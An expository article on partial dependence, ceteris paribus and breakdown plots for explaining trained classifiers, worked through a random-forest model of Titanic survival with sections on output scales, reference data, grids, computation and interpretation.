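# Partial dependence, ceteris paribus and breakdown plots for explaining a trained classifier

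## What the three plots show, and the example used to compare them

Ceteris paribus, partial dependence and breakdown plots are graphs for explaining what a trained classifier does. A classifier here is a function f that takes the recorded facts about one case and returns the probability that the case belongs to some class, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a tumour is malignant. A learning algorithm builds f from cases whose classes are already known, and f stays fixed after training. Anyone who can run f can get its output for any case, real or invented. All three plots are made by doing this many times and drawing the results.

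### Why work from the outputs alone

Methods of this kind are called "model-agnostic", which *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) defines as working for any predictive model, whatever its algorithm or architecture. *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018), a paper on a software package that draws all three plots, assumes only that the analyst can call the model's prediction function on any chosen data points.

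Inspecting the inside of a model often reveals little, even when it is possible. A single random forest or neural network may have thousands of parameters, as Staniak and Biecek (2018) point out in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, and no reader can hold that many in mind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, consider restricting the choice to simpler models a severe limitation in many applications. They prefer to treat the model as a black box, ignoring its internals, which leaves its builder free to choose any kind. This approach also makes different kinds of model comparable. A logistic regression has coefficients and a random forest has none, but both return a probability for Henry, a Titanic passenger used as the example throughout.

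Such explanations can also reveal faults that an accuracy score does not show. Staniak and Biecek cite an experiment with two classifiers trained to distinguish texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The one that scored better on the test set often relied on irrelevant words, such as prepositions, so it would be a poor choice for classifying new texts.

An analyst who works from outputs learns about f only at the inputs tried, and a flat graph can show only one or two features at a time, when the model may have dozens. Friedman (2001) introduced partial dependence plots in *Greedy function approximation* and conceded there that a collection of them can seldom depict a model comprehensively. He expected them to give "helpful clues", mainly where the model combines only a few features at once.

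### The Titanic forest and two of its passengers

The running example comes from *Datasets and models*, a chapter of an online textbook on model exploration. Its data cover 2,207 people aboard the RMS Titanic, 1,317 passengers and 890 crew. According to the data set's documentation, *titanic*, the list of people comes from the website Encyclopedia Titanica. About 32% of them survived. (The chapter's list of variables prints the shares of survivors and dead the wrong way round; more than 1,500 people died.)

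The classifier predicts survival from seven features, or input variables. They are gender, age, class, fare in pounds, port of embarkation, the number of siblings or spouses aboard, and the number of parents or children aboard. Class is first, second or third for passengers, and one of four kinds of duty for crew, such as deck crew or restaurant staff. Crew members have a fare of zero. The data also include each person's home country, but the model does not use it.

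The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of tests on the features ("is the age below 13?") and is trained on a different random sample of the cases. Each tree classifies a person as surviving or not, and the share of trees that predict survival is the predicted probability. The chapter uses the software's default of 500 trees. It fits the forest to all 2,207 people and holds none back for testing, because the example is mainly about how the model reaches its predictions rather than how good they are. The example therefore doesn't measure how well the forest would predict survival for people outside the training data.

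Two passengers serve as test cases.

| | Johnny D | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 | 47 |
| Gender | male | male |
| Class | first | first |
| Fare | £72 | £25 |
| Embarked at | Southampton | Cherbourg |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | 0 | 0 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted probability of survival | 0.422 | 0.246 |

Johnny D's prediction of 0.422 means that 211 of the 500 trees voted for his survival, and 123 voted for Henry's. The two differ in age, fare and port, and any of these differences, or some combination of them, could produce the gap of 0.176. Most people would attribute the gap to age, and they may be right, but we can't confirm that from the two predictions alone.

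The R version of the example reproduces these figures. The Python version in the same chapter limits each tree to three levels, and its forest returns about 0.370 for Johnny D and 0.301 for Henry.

### Baseline, additivity and interaction

Let x = (x₁, x₂, …, x₇) stand for one person's seven features, and f(x) for the forest's output. The plots that involve averages also need a set of cases to average over, the reference data: x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾. Here these are the people on the Titanic list, so n = 2,207. The baseline is the model's average prediction over them:

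baseline = [f(x⁽¹⁾) + f(x⁽²⁾) + … + f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)] / n

The baseline for the Titanic forest is about 0.235, well below the 32% of people who survived. A baseline is the average of the model's outputs, not of the actual outcomes, so two models trained on the same data can have different baselines.

A model is additive if its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, plus a constant c:

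f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₇(x₇)

In such a model, changing a boy's age from 8 to 47 shifts the output by g(47) − g(8), where g is the function for age. The shift is the same for a girl, a stoker or a first-class passenger. Each feature's effect is the same for everybody, and any of the three plots will recover it.

An interaction is a departure from this. Age and gender interact in a model if, with the other five features fixed,

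f(age 47, male) − f(age 8, male) ≠ f(age 47, female) − f(age 8, female)

or if the same inequality holds for some other pair of ages. The Titanic forest does contain this interaction. The chapter *Partial-dependence Profiles* draws the forest's average response to age separately for women and men, and the two curves have different shapes: the predicted survival of women varies much less with age. "The effect of age" therefore has no single answer in this model. Much of the difficulty in reading the three plots comes from this, because each deals with the missing single answer in its own way.

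### Three questions about one model

A ceteris paribus ("other things held constant") profile shows how the prediction for one case would change if one feature changed and everything else stayed the same. Changing Henry's class from first to second, while he remains a 47-year-old man from Cherbourg with a £25 ticket, lowers the forest's output from 0.246 to 0.054, according to the chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*. Computing the output for every possible class gives his whole profile for class, and computing it over a range of ages gives his profile for age.

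A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction across the whole reference data changes as one feature changes. For age, the analyst sets everyone's age to 5, say, averages the 2,207 predictions, and then repeats this for other ages. In the Titanic forest, the average drops substantially between the ages of 2 and 18. Henry is one of the 2,207 people, and his own curve need not resemble the average. The tutorial *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* warns that in complex models local behaviour may diverge from global behaviour, especially for cases in thinly populated regions of the data.

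With a breakdown plot, the analyst returns to a single case but leaves its features as they are, and explains why its prediction differs from the average one. Johnny D's prediction of 0.422 is 0.187 above the baseline, and the plot divides that 0.187 into seven contributions, some positive and some negative. This division is useful for a case like Henry's, whose prediction is only 0.011 above the baseline. His first-class ticket raises the prediction and his age lowers it, and the two roughly cancel, which the total alone would not show.

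Ceteris paribus and breakdown plots are easy to confuse because both explain one person's prediction. A breakdown plot divides Henry's prediction of 0.246 among the features, using only the values he has. A ceteris paribus profile shows how the prediction would change if one of those values were different, for example if he were 46 or 20, but doesn't divide the prediction among the features. The textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* recommends using these profiles alongside methods that divide up a prediction, because the division doesn't show how sensitive the model is to small changes.

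### Where the plots and their names come from

The partial dependence plot is the oldest of the three. Friedman devised it in 2001 to interpret gradient boosting, a method that builds a model out of many small decision trees, but he noted that it would work with any "black box" method, including neural networks and support vector machines. He also suggested drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen cases to check how far they stray from the average. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned that check into a plot with one curve for every case, and called the curves individual conditional expectations, or ICE. Breakdown plots have a separate origin. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a similar way of decomposing a classifier's predictions in 2008, which Staniak and Biecek acknowledge in the 2018 article that presented the breakDown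 package and its plots.

An ICE curve and a ceteris paribus profile are the same curve. Both show how the model's output for one case changes when only one feature changes. "Ceteris paribus" tends to refer to a plot of one case or a handful, and "ICE" to a plot that overlays the curves of a whole data set, often with their average, the partial dependence curve, drawn on top. Biecek, however, treated them differently, including ceteris paribus plots in the DALEX framework but listing ICE plots among the approaches that did not fit it. The "expectation" in ICE is the model's prediction, understood as an estimate of the expected outcome for a case with those features, and not an average over other people.

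### What the plots describe

The fall in Henry's prediction from 0.246 to 0.054 is a property of the forest. The profile does not establish that a second-class ticket would have lowered his actual chances of surviving in 1912.

*Ceteris-paribus Profiles* makes the same point with a model that predicts the survival of lung-cancer patients from details of their treatment. The profile shows how the prediction changes when the treatment in the input changes, but working out how the patient's survival would change requires a causal model. Suppose doctors reserve the most aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, and the data do not record how sick each patient was. A model trained on those data will associate aggressive treatment with early death, and may predict very well by doing so. Its profile for treatment will slope downwards even if the treatment prolongs the life of every patient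 who receives it.

A plot can mislead us about the world for two separate reasons. The first is that the model may not match the statistical pattern it was trained to capture. Friedman stated explicitly that his tools inform us about the underlying relationship between inputs and outcome only to the extent that the fitted function at least qualitatively reflects the true one. The Titanic example gives reason to take this condition seriously. *Datasets and models* fits three other models to the same people with the same seven features. For Johnny D, the forest predicts 0.42, logistic regression 0.77, gradient boosting 0.66 and a support vector machine 0.22. These cannot all be close to the true survival rate of boys like him, and even a careful explanation of any one model carries over that model's error.

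The other gap is between a statistical pattern and a cause, and a more accurate model does not close it. First- and second-class passengers survived more often, and the chapter suggests this was perhaps because their cabins were closer to the deck. If so, class affected survival only through cabin position, and a first-class passenger whose cabin was deep in the hull would have gained little from the ticket. The forest has no feature for cabin position, so it cannot separate the effect of class from the effect of where the cabin was.

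Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue more generally that reliability and faithfulness together do not justify a claim about how a phenomenon works. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither test checks whether the model works the way the phenomenon does, so together they support at most a hypothesis, which still needs outside corroboration. The argument applies fully to ceteris paribus profiles. The lung-cancer profile slopes the wrong way even though, like all such profiles, it is faithful by construction because every point on it is an output of the model.

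*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) observes that talk of "explanations", "reasons" and "decision factors" naturally leads people to infer real causes where the method has found only patterns in a model. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* adds that this risk may be greatest for the simplest plot, because analysts more readily show it to people without training. For Henry, it is safe to say that the forest returns a lower probability when his class is set to "second". Saying that travelling second class would have lowered his chances requires further assumptions about how people came to hold their tickets and what else differed between the classes, which the curve does not show.

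## Choosing the output scale, the reference data and the grid

Every point on the three plots is an output of the model or an average of outputs, so the analyst has to decide which output to plot, which cases to average over and which feature values to try. Software packages have different defaults for these choices, so two analysts can draw different curves from the same model without either making a mistake.

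### Probability, log-odds or label

The Titanic forest returns a probability of survival, p. An analyst can convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal zero when p is 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. An analyst can also convert p to a hard label, such as "survives" whenever p is above 0.5.

A profile of hard labels hides most changes in the model's prediction. Henry's prediction falls from 0.246 to 0.054 when his class changes from first to second, but his label is "dies" both times, so a profile of labels would be flat. The average of the labels is the share of people the model would classify as survivors, and it changes only when someone's prediction crosses the cut-off. It is rarely worth plotting unless a decision depends on the label alone.

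The choice between probability and log-odds is less obvious because it can create or remove an interaction. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, a and b, and its log-odds are −4 + 2a + 2b. The model is additive on the log-odds scale, so switching a on adds 2 whatever the value of b. On the probability scale, switching a on adds about 0.10 when b is off and 0.38 when b is on.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
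|---|---|---|
| Probability with a = 0 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Probability with a = 1 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| Rise from switching on a | 0.101 | 0.381 |

The effect of a is almost four times as large when b is present. The curve that converts log-odds to probability is S-shaped, steep near a probability of 0.5 and nearly flat near 0 and 1, so equal steps in log-odds become unequal steps in probability. The right scale depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many more people the model expects to survive needs probabilities, while a modeller who wonders whether a plain logistic regression would work as well should look at log-odds. A statement that two features interact is incomplete without the scale, because they can interact on one scale and not on the other.

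A reader also cannot convert a finished plot from one scale to the other. If half the reference data have b = 1, setting a to 1 gives an average probability of 0.310 but average log-odds of −1, which correspond to a probability of 0.269.

Log-odds can't be used directly for the Titanic forest. R4DS's *R Code Examples*, a rerun of the textbook's code, lists predictions ranging from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which happens when all 500 trees agree. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, and so is any average that includes one of them.

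### Models with more than two classes

With two classes, the analyst can plot either one, because the curve for dying is the curve for surviving turned upside down. A model with K classes has K curves for each feature. On the probability scale, they add up to 1 at every value of the feature, so when one curve rises, at least one other must fall.

Friedman preferred a logarithmic scale, on which each class's log-probability is compared with the average over all the classes:

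F_k(x) = log p_k(x) − [log p₁(x) + … + log p_K(x)] / K

The R package *pdp* (Greenwell, 2017) also uses this scale by default, and its users have to supply a short function to get probabilities. With two classes, F is half the log-odds, so a reader who mistakes the axis for ordinary log-odds will read every effect as half its actual size.

With three or more classes there is a worse problem, because F_k can rise while the probability of class k falls. Friedman wrote that larger values of F_k imply a higher probability of class k, which is a good rule of thumb but doesn't always hold. If a case's three class probabilities change from 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to 0.49, 0.5099 and 0.0001, the first class becomes slightly less likely, but its F rises from 1.31 to 2.82. This happens because the drop in the third probability lowers the average log probability, which is subtracted to get F. The probability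 scale is safer here for most readers.

### Why the baseline differs from the survival rate

The forest's baseline of 0.235 is lower than the actual survival rate of 0.322, or 711 survivors out of 2,207. The R4DS output accounts for the gap with a mean residual of 0.087, where a residual is the outcome (1 for survivors, 0 for the dead) minus the prediction.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance of survival do survive. The forest's average prediction is below the actual survival rate, even for the people in its training data, so it is not calibrated. A logistic regression with a constant term, fitted in the standard way, always reproduces the overall rate in its training data, but a vote among trees need not. The voting may well explain the shortfall. If 40% of a group of similar people survived,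 most trees will vote for death, and the share of votes for survival can end up well below 40%.

Henry's prediction is slightly above the baseline but 0.076 below the actual survival rate. A reader who mistakes the baseline for the survival rate would wrongly conclude that the forest predicts a better chance for Henry than the average person aboard had.

An analyst could recalibrate the forest by passing its output through a rising curve fitted to the outcomes. This would correct the average prediction, but it would also change the scale and therefore the size of every effect and interaction. The baseline also depends on the reference data, so averaging over only the 1,317 passengers, without the crew, would generally change Henry's baseline and contributions.

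### Training data or held-out data

The average can be taken over either the training data or held-out data. Common practice leans towards training data, and Greenwell's package looks for them automatically. Some practitioners prefer held-out data because the model may have overfitted, meaning it learned accidents of the training cases along with the general pattern. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) found no earlier systematic study of this choice for partial dependence, and carried one out in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*.

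They compare the curve an analyst draws with the curve that the true relationship would give over the whole population. At any one value of the feature, the expected squared error of the drawn curve splits up as follows:

expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Model bias is the learning method's systematic error, meaning how far its predictions are off on average over many training samples, after the other features are averaged out. Estimation bias can arise when the cases in the average were also used to train the model. For partial dependence, this bias is zero on held-out data, but the theory doesn't determine its value on training data. Model variance is how much the curves vary between models trained on different samples. It can't exceed the average variance of the individual predictions, and averaging usually makes it smaller.

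Estimation variance arises because the curve is an average over a random sample of n cases. At each feature value, it equals the variance of the predictions across cases divided by n. Usually only the shape of the curve matters, so analysts often centre it by subtracting its mean height. After centring, only interactions contribute to this variance. In an additive model, all the ceteris paribus profiles for a feature are parallel, so an average over ten people has the same shape as an average over ten thousand.

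To see how large each part is, Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three known functions, each with four to seven features, two of them irrelevant. One function has two strongly correlated features (correlation 0.9), one is a standard test function with several kinds of curve, and one comes from the physics of wave interference. They used samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases and two learning methods: XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves, with pairwise interactions included. They trained a carefully tuned version and a deliberately overfitted version of each.

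They then computed the curves in three ways. In the first, they trained on all the cases and averaged over the same cases. In the second, they trained on 80% and averaged over the remaining 20%. In the third, five-fold cross-validation, they trained each of five models on a different four fifths of the data, computed its curve on the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves. They repeated everything 30 times with fresh data.

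Training data did no visible harm. For a correlated feature, with tuned XGBoost and 10,000 cases, the bias was 0.414 on training data, 0.420 on held-out data and 0.422 with cross-validation. Even the overfitted models showed no systematic penalty. What did matter was the number of cases, as the variances for one interacting feature of the standard test function show (XGBoost, 1,250 cases):

| | Training data | Held-out fifth | Cross-validation |
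|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted: model variance | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| Overfitted: estimation variance | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Tuned: model variance | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Tuned: estimation variance | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The held-out fifth has a fifth as many cases and about five times the estimation variance, which matches the formula. In a separate experiment, Heiß and colleagues averaged the true function, instead of a model's predictions, over samples of 10 to 1,000,000 cases. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n for the interacting feature and was negligible at every sample size for a feature with no interactions. Accumulated local effects (ALE), a related curve built from small local changes in prediction, depend more on sample size. With overfitted XGBoost and correlated features, the total variance of the ALE curve for one feature was 0.10 on training data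 and 0.53 on the held-out fifth.

Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe in practice and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when a model may have overfitted. In the table, though, model variance is much larger than estimation variance in every column, so the choice of cases to average over is the smaller problem. Held-out data also did worse partly because those models were trained on only 1,000 of the 1,250 cases. Once a model is finished, training and held-out data differ only in estimation variance, and a large held-out set would remove that difference.

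Cross-validation has the drawback that its curve averages five models, and the model in use may not be one of them. The curve describes what a learning method tends to find in such data, so it doesn't help explain why one particular forest gave Johnny D a prediction of 0.422. The simulations also used numerical outcomes rather than classes, few features, and reference data from the same population as the training data. If a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients, an average over the training data describes the wrong people, however large the training set is. The Titanic forest was trained on all 2,207 people, so there is no separate group to use as reference data.

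### Bands from refitted models

A single partial dependence curve does not show how much it would change with another training sample. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, illustrate this with an outcome that depends on nine features but not on a tenth. They trained a random forest on 100 cases and plotted its partial dependence on the irrelevant feature. They then drew ten more curves from the same forest, each averaged over a different sample of 100 cases, and another ten from forests fitted to new samples. The true curve is flat, so any slope is noise, and only the repeated curves show how much noise there is.

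An analyst who wants to describe one particular forest can keep it fixed and repeatedly resample the cases in the average. To learn about the relationship in the data, the analyst should also refit the model each time.

Christoph Molnar, Timo Freiesleben and colleagues turned the second procedure into confidence intervals in 2023, in work on which Heiß and colleagues build. The analyst fits M models to different samples, computes the partial dependence curve of each, and calculates the variance of the M curves at every feature value v:

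variance(v) = { [PD₁(v) − mean(v)]² + … + [PD_M(v) − mean(v)]² } / (M − 1)

This variance determines the width of a band around the average curve. If each refit also averages over new cases, the band includes estimation variance as well as model variance.

Most analysts have one data set and draw overlapping samples from it. Models fitted to overlapping samples resemble one another more than models fitted to fresh data would, so the band is too narrow unless the analyst corrects for the overlap.

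A band also leaves out bias, because all the refitted models may make the same mistake. In the simulation with correlated features, tuned XGBoost with 1,250 cases and held-out averaging gave a variance of 0.0123 for one curve, which is a standard deviation of about 0.11. A band of two standard deviations on either side would reach 0.22 from the average curve, but the typical bias was 0.54, so the band would miss the true curve over much of its length. With 10,000 cases, the bias was still 0.42.

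### How many cases and which feature values

Some packages average over a sample of the reference data to save time. DALEX's function for partial dependence plots samples 100 cases by default, according to its help page, *Dataset Level Variable Profile as Partial Dependence or Accumulated Local Dependence Explanations*. The corresponding function in ingredients, a companion package that DALEX relies on, samples 500 by default, according to its help page, *Partial-dependence Profiles*.

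A hundred cases can be too few. If the predictions at some age have a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.03, against about 0.013 for 500. The same people supply every point on the curve, so much of this error moves the whole curve up or down. The error distorts the curve's shape only to the extent that people's individual profiles differ in shape. They differ when there are interactions, which are often what the analyst is looking for. With only 2,207 people on the Titanic list, there is little reason to sample, and DALEX will use everyone if the analyst sets N to NULL.

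The grid is the list of feature values at which the software evaluates the model. For a categorical feature such as class, the list is all the categories. For a numerical feature such as age or fare, ingredients' *Internal Function for Split Points for Selected Variables* defaults to 101 points placed at quantiles. A quantile grid has about the same number of cases between each pair of neighbouring points, so the points are closer together where there are more data. An even grid has equal gaps between points. DALEX uses an even grid for ceteris paribus profiles, but RDocumentation describes quantiles as the default for the same setting, so it's worth checking which grid a given plot used.

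Molnar and colleagues recommend using quantiles, or values sampled from the data, for the grid. When a feature has a few extreme values, an evenly spaced grid puts many points between them and the rest of the data, where the model had little or no training data. But quantiles can be redundant when many observations share a value. The 890 crew members on the Titanic list all have a fare of zero, so about 40 of the 101 quantiles for fare are the same.

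A grid can also miss a narrow effect. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, imagine a fraud model that has learned to assign a higher risk to people who leave their salary at a form's default of 60,000. Even a grid of 1,000 salaries may skip that value. For models made of decision trees, they propose using every threshold at which a tree splits on the feature as the grid. This gives the exact curve because the model's output changes only at those thresholds. In a model trained on card transactions, 66 thresholds gave the complete curve for the transaction amount, while 100 evenly spaced points did not locate its jumps exactly.

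### What the plots cost to compute

The direct method, usually called brute force, makes one prediction for every combination of case and grid value. The R code in *calculate variable profile* copies each case once per grid value, overwrites one column and runs the model on the enlarged table. For age on the Titanic list, 101 values and 2,207 people mean 222,907 predictions, each from 500 trees. This is easy for a modern computer, but the work grows with the number of cases, grid values and features multiplied together. A coarser grid is often enough. For a feature with 446 distinct values, Greenwell suggests that far fewer points give very reasonable results, and shows a version with 30.

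Friedman described a shortcut for decision trees in 2001. To find the partial dependence at age 8, the software starts at the top of a tree with a weight of 1. At a test on age, it follows the branch for an eight-year-old. At a test on any other feature, it follows both branches and divides the weight between them in proportion to the training cases that went each way. The result is the weighted average of the values at the ends of the branches.

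The shortcut is an approximation, and can give different curves for two trees that make identical predictions. An invented tree splits first on sex, with 80% of the training cases male, and predicts 0.7 for all females, 0.6 for boys and 0.2 for men. At age 8 the shortcut returns 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62, which is also the brute-force answer. A second tree makes the same predictions but splits on age first and then sex. If half the children in the data are boys, the shortcut returns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 for this tree, because it takes the shares of each sex from children only.

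In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, this shortcut is called "recursion". *Partial dependence plots*, a page from an older version of its user guide, warns that recursion always averages over the trees' training data. The data the analyst passes in only set the grid. An analyst who passes in only the women to get an average over women will instead get an average over everyone in the training data.

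WOODELF++, which Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker published in May 2026, computes exact averages over any chosen reference data. An exact average requires, for each leaf of a tree, the share of reference cases that pass every test on the path to that leaf, ignoring tests on the plotted feature. The algorithm collects these shares in one pass through the data, after which extra grid values take very little computation. With n cases, k grid values, f features and T trees of depth D with L leaves each, the work grows as k·f·n·T·D for brute force and as n·T·L + k·T·L·D + T·L·D·2^D for WOODELF++, which no longer multiplies n by k.

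Wettenstein and colleagues timed the methods on a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using a model of 100 trees. They included FastPD, an exact algorithm from 2025 that also exploits the structure of trees. These are the times to compute the curves for all the features on an ordinary processor:

| Grid values per feature | scikit-learn, brute force | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
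| 5 | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 10 | 112.4 minutes | 99 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| 100 | 19 hours (estimated) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |

On a second data set, with 4.9 million rows, WOODELF++ took 96 seconds for 100 grid values, compared with an estimated 17 hours for brute force. The older approximation was already fast, taking 3.3 seconds on the fraud data with five grid values, so the new algorithms' contribution is exact results in a tolerable running time. The test trees were at most six levels deep. The factor 2^D doubles with each additional level, so the advantage should shrink for the much deeper trees in many random forests.

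Neural networks and support vector machines still require brute force, which means running the whole model on every case. So do some plots of tree models, depending on the output scale. The fast algorithms process each tree separately and add up the results. This works for probabilities in a random forest, where the prediction is an average over trees. In a gradient-boosted classifier, the trees usually add up to log-odds, so the fast algorithms give the average log-odds, and an analyst who wants the average probability must use brute force instead.

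## Drawing and reading a ceteris paribus profile

A ceteris paribus profile involves only one case, so it is cheap to compute: a 101-point grid takes 101 predictions. For a case x and a feature j, the profile is the function

h(z) = f(x with feature j set to z)

When z is the value the case really has, h(z) equals f(x), so the profile always includes the actual prediction. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* describes the procedure for a numerical feature, which comes down to five steps:

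1. Choose a grid of values z₁, …, z_K across the feature's range.
2. Make K copies of the case.
3. In each copy, replace the feature's value with one of the grid values and leave the other features alone.
4. Run the model on the copies.
5. Plot the outputs against the grid values, join them with a line, and put a dot at the case's real value and prediction.

For a categorical feature, the profile uses bars or separate dots instead of a line, because there are no values between categories such as "second class" and "third class". The plot becomes unwieldy for a feature with thousands of categories, such as postcode.

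### Henry's ticket class

*Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives the forest's predicted probabilities for Henry in six of the seven classes, leaving out victualling crew. The forest has 500 trees, so each probability corresponds to a number of votes out of 500.

| Class entered for Henry | Predicted survival | Trees voting for survival | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (his real class) | 0.246 | 123 | |
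| Second | 0.054 | 27 | −0.192 |
| Third | 0.100 | 50 | −0.146 |
| Deck crew | 0.454 | 227 | +0.208 |
| Engineering crew | 0.096 | 48 | −0.150 |
| Restaurant staff | 0.092 | 46 | −0.154 |

Only the first row describes the real Henry. The others describe hypothetical men with the same age, sex, port, £25 fare and lack of family aboard, some more plausible than others. *Datasets and models* gives average fares of about £89 in first class, £22 in second and £13 in third. A £25 fare is low for first class and ordinary for second, so the second-class Henry is more typical in this respect than the real one. The figure of 0.054 is therefore fairly solid evidence that the forest gives a much lower probability to an otherwise identical man in second class.

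The third-class Henry paid about twice the usual fare, and his prediction of 0.100 is higher than the second-class one. This ordering does not extend to passengers as a whole, among whom those in second class survived more often than those in third.

The deck-crew figure is the strangest, because all crew members have a fare of zero and a deck hand with a £25 ticket matches nobody in the training data. The forest's trees group him with crew if they test class and with passengers if they test fare. The high prediction probably reflects the real deck crew, who make up 3% of the list, or about 66 people, and survived about as often as first-class passengers. The figure correctly reports the forest's output for this record, but it is weak evidence about any person who could have been aboard. To get a prediction for a realistic deck hand, the analyst would also have to set the fare to zero, and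 the result would no longer be a one-feature profile.

### Henry's age in two models

The same chapter shows Henry's age profile for the forest and a logistic regression. Both curves fall with age overall. The logistic curve is smooth and substantially higher below about age 20, while the forest's is jagged and much higher only below about 13.

The logistic regression's profile is smooth because the model passes age through a spline, a flexible smooth curve, then adds the effects of the other features and converts the total to a probability. The forest's profile is a staircase because a tree's vote can change only at the ages where it splits. Up to 500 trees contribute steps, and the height of every step is a multiple of 0.002.

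The disagreement about the age at which childhood ends matters more. For a 16-year-old with Henry's other features, the logistic regression's prediction has already begun to rise, but the forest's has not. The profiles contain only predictions, so an analyst would need to check the actual survival of boys aged about 13 to 20 to see which model is closer to the truth.

### Level, slope, jumps and flat stretches

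The height of a profile depends on all the features, including the ones that stay fixed, so we read the effect of age from the differences between points on the same curve. At Henry's real age of 47, the logistic regression gives 0.432 and the forest 0.246, but this gap doesn't show how either model uses age.

The profile's slope shows how sensitive the prediction is to a small change. Biecek relates it to the local importance measured by LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simpler model. The slope is useful for smooth models, but a forest's profile is a step function, with zero slope almost everywhere and no defined slope at the steps. For a forest, it's better to choose a meaningful interval, such as 40 to 50 years, and read off the total change in the prediction.

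A jump in the curve means that the model has a threshold, and it is worth finding out where the threshold came from. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* compares four models that predict patients' deaths. One consists of handwritten rules, and its curve jumps for patients over 80. The curves of the models trained on data rise quickly from age 60 instead. If plotting software joins the outputs at ages 12 and 14 with a straight line, a jump at 13 looks like a gradual slope.

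The tutorial also treats isolated narrow peaks and unexpected reversals of direction as signs that a model may be unstable, and describes them as common in random forests. If a peak at age 33 disappears when the analyst refits the forest to resampled data, it was probably due to chance in the training sample.

A flat stretch in a profile can mean that the model ignores the feature, or that it uses the feature for other people but not for this one. Sejong Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, distinguishes two ways the second can happen. A feature is "gated" when an unmet condition on another feature removes its effect. If a lender's model requires both a good income and low debts, an applicant with high debts has a flat income profile, because the debts rule out approval at any income. A feature is "redundant" when other features already produce the same result.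 If the model accepts either a guarantor or a house as security, an applicant with both has a flat profile for each.

To tell these cases from a feature the model ignores, Oh also runs the reverse experiment, putting the applicant's value into other people's records. If their predictions move, the model uses the feature. Oh then checks whether the applicant's other features reproduce the lost effect, which they do under redundancy but not under gating. In tests on functions with known logic, this procedure correctly identified redundancy and gating about three quarters of the time each. The interaction value alone could not separate them.

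### Marking the real case and the data

Every point on the curve except the dot is the prediction for an invented case, and these cases generally become less believable further from the dot. Goldstein and colleagues therefore mark each curve at its observed value. They also put ticks along the axis at the deciles, which divide the data into ten equal groups. Another option is a "rug", which has one small tick for every case in the data. Fares on the Titanic list run from 0 to £512, with most of them near the bottom, so a rug under Henry's fare profile would show that much of the curve is based on very few cases.

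A rug shows only how common a value is in the whole data set, not among people like Henry. Many people have a fare of zero, but none of them is a first-class passenger like him. Unrealistic combinations like this are a general problem when features are correlated.

### Ranking profiles by how much they vary

With dozens of features, an analyst needs to know which profiles to look at first. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* suggests drawing them as a grid of very small plots, which works best if they all share one vertical scale. To put them in order, *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, another chapter of the textbook, measures how far each profile strays on average from the real prediction:

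score = [ |h(z₁) − f(x)| + … + |h(z_K) − f(x)| ] / K

Henry's scores are 0.337 for gender, 0.169 for siblings or spouses, 0.167 for age, 0.143 for class, 0.099 for fare, 0.024 for port and 0.010 for parents or children. The gender score averages over two values, and "male" contributes nothing because it is Henry's own. The prediction for "female" must therefore differ from Henry's 0.246 by 2 × 0.337 = 0.674, so the forest would give a woman with his other features a probability of 0.920.

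The ranking depends on how the analyst weights the values. Henry's score for siblings or spouses is high because the formula gives rare large families the same weight as the common value of zero. When the chapter averages over the values people actually have, this feature loses much of its relative importance. Gender's score also falls, to about 0.15, because only 22% of the people aboard were women. An analyst can use equal weights to study what the model could do and observed weights to study ordinary variation. With either weighting, the scores don't show the direction of a feature's effect or add up to the prediction, so they can't replace the profiles or a breakdown plot.

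Analysts can extend such scores from one case to the whole model. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) computes a score for each curve and then averages the scores across cases, so that rising and falling curves don't cancel.

### Comparing models and cases

Profiles from two models can share a plot if they use the same case and output scale. For Henry's fare, the logistic regression's curve rises slightly while the forest's falls, and the gap widens as the fare increases. The statement "a more expensive ticket raises his predicted chances" is therefore true only of the logistic regression.

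Kuźba, Baranowska and Biecek (2019), in *pyCeterisParibus*, compare three models of Titanic survival by plotting their ceteris paribus profiles for one man. They find that XGBoost predicts a higher chance of survival for children than a random forest does. They also say that XGBoost clearly fits better than logistic regression, but judging fit requires comparing predictions with the outcomes of many people, which the plot does not include.

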